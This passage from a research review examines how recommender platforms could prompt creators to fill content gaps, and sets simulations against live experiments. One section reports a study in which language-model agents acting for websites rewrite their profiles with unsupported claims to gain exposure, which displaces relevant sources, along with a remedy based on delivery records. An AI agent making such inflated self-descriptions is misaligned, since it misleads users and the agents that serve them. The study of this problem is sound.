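In the invented example, suppose her estimate of 3 for option 1 comes from a skill of 0.5 and an expected audience of 6. She is right about her skill, but the true audience is 16. She will switch only if she expects an audience of more than 10, which would make option 1 worth more than 5. If she fully trusts the platform, a promise just above 10 is enough. With trust of 0.5, the platform must promise more than 14, and with trust of 0.25, more than 22, which it can't deliver.

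The prompting policy therefore has two phases. The platform first promises the creator the audience she already gets for what she already makes, and it keeps this promise until her trust is high enough. It then prompts her to make the new item with the smallest promise that will persuade her. If her trust falls too far because the audience doesn't match the promise, the platform returns to the first phase. Prasad and colleagues prove that, as long as some promise can persuade her, this very probably ends with her making the new item and having no reason to switch back. It may be slow, since their upper bound on the time needed grows with the cube of the number of attempts she needs to learn what an item is worth.

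Some creators underrate their skill at a kind of content so much that no audience the platform could offer would persuade them to try it. The platform may still lead them to it in steps if success at one kind of content gives them confidence in another, as when a creator who does well with snorkelling videos comes to believe she could make scuba videos.

Prompting many creators at once is harder because the platform can't promise the same audience to two of them. Sometimes creators also have to change subjects at the same time. If two creators would each be better at the other's subject, moving one first temporarily puts both on the same subject and leaves users interested in the other subject with no creator. Prasad and colleagues therefore plan all the prompts and matches together as one large optimisation problem.

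They tested prompting on small cases with 5 or 10 creators and 30 to 100 users. Averaged over all periods, it raised users' utility by about 5% to 11% in fully invented cases and by 3% to 4% in cases based on MovieLens film ratings, compared with the best possible plan without prompts, in which the platform still adjusts its matching as creators change what they make. The gains varied widely. In one set of cases the average gain was 5.8% with a standard deviation of 6.2%, so prompting made little difference in many of them.

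In one set of MovieLens cases, adaptive matching without prompts beat a fixed matching by 61.8% on average, the largest figure in the paper. Prompting then added 3.5%. On this evidence, a platform with a fixed matching should adapt to what creators already do before it starts prompting them.

The method is also far from usable at scale. With 50 possible items, 10 creators, 100 users and 5 periods, a leading commercial solver had found no feasible plan after 12 hours. The creators' mistakes were invented even in the MovieLens cases, because there was no data on them, and the gain from correcting mistakes depends on how large they are. The model assumes that the platform knows creators' skills perfectly and that no creator refuses a prompt in the hope that a rival will move instead. It also leaves open how to turn a point in embedding space into a suggestion that someone could follow.

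### Checking claims against results

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, cite the agenda and apply its approach to a newer kind of platform, where a user's AI agent chooses which websites to consult for a request. The agent must choose before seeing any of their documents, using only a short profile written by each website's own AI agent. The websites take the place of creators, and this time it is the platform that lacks information, because it can't tell in advance whether a profile is true.

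Their simulation, WildRegistry, replays real search requests in their original order to 100 websites with about 18 million documents. The main experiment covers 60 active days and 4,675 requests. Ten of the websites are adaptive, meaning their agents can rewrite the websites' profiles after each day, using only the records of requests that reached them. The other 90 profiles never change. A language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, plays all the agents.

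Rewriting increased the ten websites' exposure by 48.6%. Exposure is their share of the citations in final answers, weighted by position. The quality of the user agent's selections fell by 1.25 points, from 51.91 to 50.66 on a 100-point scale. The loss was modest, but only a tenth of the websites were rewriting. It was about twice as large, 2.66 points, on requests for which none of the ten had relevant content, because their claims displaced websites that did. The profiles hardly changed over the last 20 days, so the system had settled into an equilibrium that was worse for users than the starting point. But Guo and colleagues measure only whether profiles stop changing, which does not prove that no website could have gained from a different strategy.

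Their remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, uses the platform's records of which websites were cited. One part, Credit, adds a note to a website's profile when an answer to a similar earlier request cited one of its documents. The other, Withhold, drops a website from the selection if the website has changed its profile and the user agent has chosen it at least twice for similar requests without ever citing it. For a request about golf tourism in Spain, for example, Withhold removed Academia.edu, and its place went to the Guardian, which had a record of useful articles.

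| Policy | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten websites | Welfare Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 51.91 | 5.11 | 0 by definition |
| Rewriting | 50.66 | 7.60 | 0 by definition |
| Rewriting, Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 | −0.02 |
| Rewriting, Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 | 0.78 |
| Rewriting, both | 52.80 | 7.34 | 2.01 |

Welfare Gain combines the first two columns. Rewriting lowered quality for users by 1.25 points and raised the ten websites' exposure by 2.49 units, so Guo and colleagues value a unit of exposure at about half a point. With both parts of the remedy, quality is 2.14 points higher than under rewriting alone and exposure is 0.26 units lower, which gives a Welfare Gain of $2.14-0.5\times0.26=2.01$. Most of this gain comes from restoring the quality lost to rewriting, since selection quality is 0.89 points higher than with no rewriting at all.

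The measure also leaves out the exposure of the other 90 websites. The number of citations in an answer is fixed, so the other websites lose whatever the ten gain. Under the remedy the ten kept 89.7% of their extra exposure, so the others regained little of what they had lost. Guo and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that total exposure barely varies between policies. That is a good reason to leave out the total, but the division of exposure also matters under an agenda whose goal is value for all participants.

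By the end, the share of claims in the websites' profiles with no record of delivery behind them was 43.8% lower under the remedy than under rewriting alone. To test whether this improved selection on its own, Guo and colleagues gave the same selecting agent the profiles from each run, without any notes or removals. The agent chose better by 2.47 points with the profiles written under the remedy. The change in the platform's rules led self-interested websites to describe themselves more accurately without any payments, which is what mechanism design aims to achieve.

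The result held in most further tests. Two more full replays produced Welfare Gains of 1.31 and 1.58, a second group of ten websites produced 1.90, and an agent with more freedom to rewrite produced 1.78. Users and adaptive websites also benefited when 30% of the websites were adaptive. In 30-day runs with three different language models, the gain ranged from 1.02 to 3.51, although rewriting had not reduced selection quality with one of them, Qwen. The remedy ranked first among the policies tested whenever users' interests got at least a third of the weight. The weakest result for the websites came when agents could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles. Selection quality still improved, from 50.94 to 51.97, but exposure fell from 6.94 to 5.42, so the websites kept less than half of what they had gained.

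There are two reasons for some caution about differences this small. A language model, GPT-4o, graded the documents' relevance, and a person who regraded 96 of them gave the same grade to only 56, though nearly all the disagreements were by a single grade. Better selection also hardly changed the answers users would read, whose average correctness score from another model rose from 4.554 to 4.571.

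### What the models assume about creators

All three studies had to make assumptions about how creators behave. In each simulation by Mladenov and colleagues, every creator has the same threshold and can only stay or leave. Prasad and colleagues generate mistaken beliefs at random and assume a formula for trust. Guo and colleagues use a language model, which is easier to defend because a real website's agent would probably be one too. But all their adaptive websites use the same model and rewriting procedure, whereas real companies would try different strategies and copy the ones that worked.

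A simulation can therefore show that a remedy works if creators behave in a certain way, but not how many creators are close to leaving, how badly they misjudge demand, or whether they would believe a platform that promised them an audience. If a platform overestimated how large an audience creators need to stay, for example, it would send users to second-best creators who would have stayed anyway.

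## What tests with people and live platforms show

The simulations assume that a platform can tell creators what content is missing, and that creators respond to advice and to the size of their audience. Researchers have tested the first assumption mainly by asking people to rate descriptions of imaginary films, and the second by changing how much attention creators get on live platforms.

### Describing items that don't exist

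A content gap is an item that does not exist but would benefit users and creators. A platform can search for gaps in embedding space, for example where many users' points lie close together with no item nearby. But a film-maker can't act on coordinates such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.08). An ordinary language model can't turn them into a description either, because it can't interpret positions in that space and there is no existing film at that point to describe.

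In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (2023), Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, including Boutilier and Mladenov, built the Embedding Language Model (ELM) to translate such points into words. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it. ELM adds an adapter, a small neural network that converts an item's embedding into a vector of the same kind, so the embedding can take the place of a film's title in a prompt.

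The researchers used MovieLens 25M, a set of 25 million ratings of 62,423 films. They gave a larger model the films' titles and had it perform 24 tasks, such as summarising a plot or comparing two films. ELM then learned to produce the same texts from the embeddings alone. The researchers found it essential to train the adapter first, with the rest of the model fixed, before training everything together.

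For each task, 100 people rated ELM's texts about real films that the researchers had held back from training. On a scale from 0 to 1, plot summaries scored 0.87 for consistency with the plot, but descriptions of what two films had in common scored 0.37.

A hypothetical film has no plot to check a description against, so the researchers converted ELM's descriptions back into embeddings and measured how close they came to the original points. For points halfway between *Forrest Gump* and another film, ELM came closer than GPT-4 and another text-only model. Its consistency tended to fall as the points moved further from real films, which is a problem for a tool meant to describe the gaps between them. The film embeddings came from plot descriptions and reviews, so they already contained the kind of information ELM had to express. Embeddings learned from ratings, which many recommenders use,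 may contain much less of it.

### Rewriting a film until it fills a gap

Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, reversed the process. Their system, EAGLE, starts with a description of an existing film, rewrites it, and checks where the new version falls in embedding space. They define a general content-gap score for a point $z$, given the existing items $D$:

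$$U(z)=\sum_{\text{users}}U_{\text{user}}(z)+\sum_{\text{creators}}U_{\text{creator}}(z)+\sum_{x\in D}U_d(\text{distance from }x\text{ to }z).$$

The three terms represent value to users, value to creators and distance from what already exists. The experiments used a simpler score that considers one user at a time and leaves creators out:

$$U(z)=\langle z_u,z\rangle+\lambda\sum_{m\in N(z)}\lVert z-z_m\rVert.$$

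Here $\langle z_u,z\rangle$ is the dot product of the user's and the film's embeddings, $N(z)$ contains the three nearest existing films, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on novelty. Both parts of the score can grow without limit as a point moves further in the user's direction, so a very high-scoring point may not correspond to any possible film. EAGLE avoids this by scoring only points that come from an actual description.

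The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini Ultra, writes 100 possible edits for each film, half of them tailored to a particular user. One example for *Inception* adds a rival team of dream thieves.
2. The researchers select ten edits per film that cover a wide range of directions in embedding space, using a statistical method called G-optimal design. They train a small model to suggest edits like these. This is the reference policy, which gives the next step a varied starting point.
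3. Reinforcement learning improves the small model. It suggests an edit, Gemini Ultra rewrites the description, and the cycle repeats. Only the final text earns a reward, equal to its content-gap score, so the system can make an edit that lowers the score at first but leads to a better film. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the reference policy.

To evaluate the results, 124 paid raters read a user's profile and descriptions of two films, one real and one that the system had rewritten in five steps. The films appeared in random order, and raters did not know which was real. They judged the films once for a MovieLens user and once for themselves.

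| Method | Content-gap score | Raters preferring the new film for the user | Raters preferring it for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.57 | 31% | 37% |
| Reference policy alone, wide exploration | 0.51 | 51% | 67% |
| EAGLE, starting from the best immediate edits | 0.69 | 71% | 69% |
| EAGLE, starting from wide exploration | 0.74 | 76% | 74% |

Most raters preferred the real film to ELM's version, but about three quarters preferred EAGLE's version to the real film. Much of this gain came from tailored edits. Without them, the share preferring EAGLE's version fell to 54% for the MovieLens user. EAGLE raised the scores of low-rated films by about 30% but lowered those of highly rated films by about 5%.

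The content-gap score did not always match the raters' preferences. When the researchers replaced Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 as the rewriting model, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.65, but the share of raters who preferred the new film for the user rose from 76% to 86%. Raters may have been responding partly to the quality of the writing. Either way, a platform that chose gaps by this score alone could choose the wrong ones.

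These early results are promising, but the raters judged descriptions of films that no creator had made, and a film with a good description can still turn out badly. Suiting one user is also not enough, because a creator needs an audience large enough to justify making the film.

### Later systems and tools in use

More recent systems have not closed this gap. *FACE* (2025) turns embeddings learned from users' behaviour into keywords, which a language model can use to write a title and description. Its user study covered explanations of why existing books might suit 40 Amazon users, but did not cover proposals for new books.

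In *Gap Detection*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for gaps in the meanings of texts. They score each point by multiplying its relevance to a query by its distance from the nearest existing answer, so a point must do reasonably well on both. Language models then turn the point into a few concepts and a sentence. Across 90 open-ended questions, the method made the answers about 11% less similar to one another on average. But Yu and colleagues measured "demand" as similarity to the question, and they did not ask people whether the new answers were better.

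YouTube, which Google owns, already shows creators a simpler kind of content gap. Tubefilter (2021) reported that YouTube had launched a feature identifying searches for which viewers can't find good results. In YouTube's demonstration, a fair number of people wanted to know how to install Chrome OS on a PC, but few videos explained it. Because these gaps come from search terms, they are already in words, but they include only what users know how to ask for. YouTube also offers creators AI-generated video ideas with indicators of likely audience interest. Its guides to these tools include no promise of an audience, which a content prompt would include, and no figures on whether the resulting videos do better.

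The best live evidence on AI-written suggestions comes from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a tool that rewrites advertisers' text and lets them use, edit or ignore the results. They used past ads that differed only in wording to train a model, AdLlama, to write text likely to attract clicks. For ten weeks in 2024, the tool gave 34,849 US advertisers suggestions from either AdLlama or a model that imitated selected ads.

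Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those without it. They created 18.5% more variations of their ads, but no more ads overall. This shows that suggestions informed by audience data can change what people publish and how audiences respond. The result is weaker evidence about content gaps, because accepting a new sentence for an ad is much easier than making an unfamiliar kind of video. The higher click-through rate also doesn't show that viewers were better off.

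### How creators respond to more attention

Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analysed a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform in Asia. It covered 960,401 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers. For two weeks in 2022, the platform ranked videos from half of these creators higher. The promoted creators got about 3.7 times as much exposure as the others and posted 5.87% more videos. Viewers liked and commented on the videos at about the same rates, so the extra output did not seem to reduce quality.

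This is clear evidence that attention affects output, but the response was small for such a large boost. Hu and colleagues conclude that the boost had a stronger effect on the more popular of these small creators, who made about seven times as many extra videos per creator as the rest. But the more popular creators already posted far more, and a rough calculation from the published results gives an increase of about 3% for them and 6% for the rest.

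Facebook found an even smaller average response. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed posts by a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Likes rose by 26% and comments by 9%, but the producers posted only 0.19% more.

The effect varied widely around this average. Lada and colleagues trained one model to predict how much each producer would post with the boost, another to predict it without, and a third to predict the difference. When they split producers by the third model's most important feature, posting rose by 1.5% in one group and 0.11% in the other. Facebook then used such models in its ranking to favour producers who were likely to post more in response. This closely resembles the agenda's idea of recommending with future supply in mind,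 but it also creates the kind of incentive problem that mechanism design addresses. A creator who posts regardless of her audience gets a lower score, so one who understood the rule could gain by posting less whenever her audience shrank.

LinkedIn tested a change similar to the repair in the eight-user example. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) reports an experiment that moved attention from members who received many likes and comments to members who received few. Treated members were 0.3% more likely to post, counting both those who gained attention and those who lost it. The paper concludes that such redistribution can be worthwhile, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). LinkedIn later changed its ranking to account for the value of feedback to creators. According to *Feedback Shaping* (2021), this benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without making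 the feed worse for readers.

Evidence on payments is less consistent. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which sharing advertising revenue increased video contributions and another in which financial incentives did not reliably improve quality or platform profits.

### What promoting smaller creators costs viewers

Hu and colleagues also analysed an experiment with 13.6 million viewers over eleven days in December 2022. For a third of the viewers, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool it could recommend. These viewers' watch time rose by 0.33%, probably because videos by more popular creators were better on average. Viewers finished 36% of those videos, compared with 16% of small creators' videos.

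Hu and colleagues report that watch time fell among the most active viewers, and suggest that these viewers value variety more. The difference in response between active and less active viewers is statistically significant, but watch time among active viewers fell by only about 0.1%, and given the published standard errors, that drop could be due to chance.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, found a larger drop in viewing when a major video platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators to a random group of users. Those users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. The experiment changed what they saw, not who saw their own videos, so a change in audience can't explain the extra uploads. Perhaps seeing videos by less popular creators made posting seem more achievable. This effect can't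 occur in the eight-user example, where users and creators are separate people.

These experiments support the agenda's claim that the recommendations people like most now may not lead to the most content later. They measured the immediate loss to viewers from supporting small creators, but not the value of the extra videos over months or years, so they do not show that viewers benefit overall.

Small changes can also have unexpectedly large effects because recommenders learn from how users react. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a campaign that changed the ranking of at most one in 400 videos shown to treated users. Engagement rose about as much as it did with many more direct interventions, which the paper attributes partly to the recommender's adaptation. A model that includes users and creators but keeps the recommender's estimates fixed would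 miss this effect.

### Whether creators leave below a fixed audience

The experiments provide little support for a viability threshold that is the same for every creator. Many people with tiny audiences continue to post, and Facebook's producers differed widely in how much they responded to attention. Hu and colleagues also cite Foerderer and co-authors (2023), who found that after a star creator left a platform, other creators cut their contributions by 17% to 20%, mostly by making less rather than by leaving. In the eight-user example, by contrast, P1 takes over P2's audience.

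But these results don't rule out thresholds. The experiments mostly increased creators' audiences and measured posting rather than departures, and those with a reported duration lasted only weeks. A small average response could also come from a few creators who would otherwise have stopped posting. Thresholds seem more plausible for people who make a living from their content, because they have to cover their costs.

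If most creators cut back gradually instead, the case for moving users to support them is weaker. In the eight-user example, moving users might then add only a little content rather than save a creator's entire output.

No published experiment appears to have tested either of the agenda's main proposals for creators on a live platform: matching users according to viability thresholds, or sending content prompts. The closest is a three-week experiment on a leading short-video platform, which Yao, Liao and colleagues report in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024). They identify information asymmetry as the main reason that competition between creators can leave users worse off, and argue that platforms should tell creators more about demand. Their experiment produced statistically significant gains in user engagement and content diversity.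 This is encouraging for the agenda's approach, but three weeks is too short to show whether creators stay longer or earn enough to continue.
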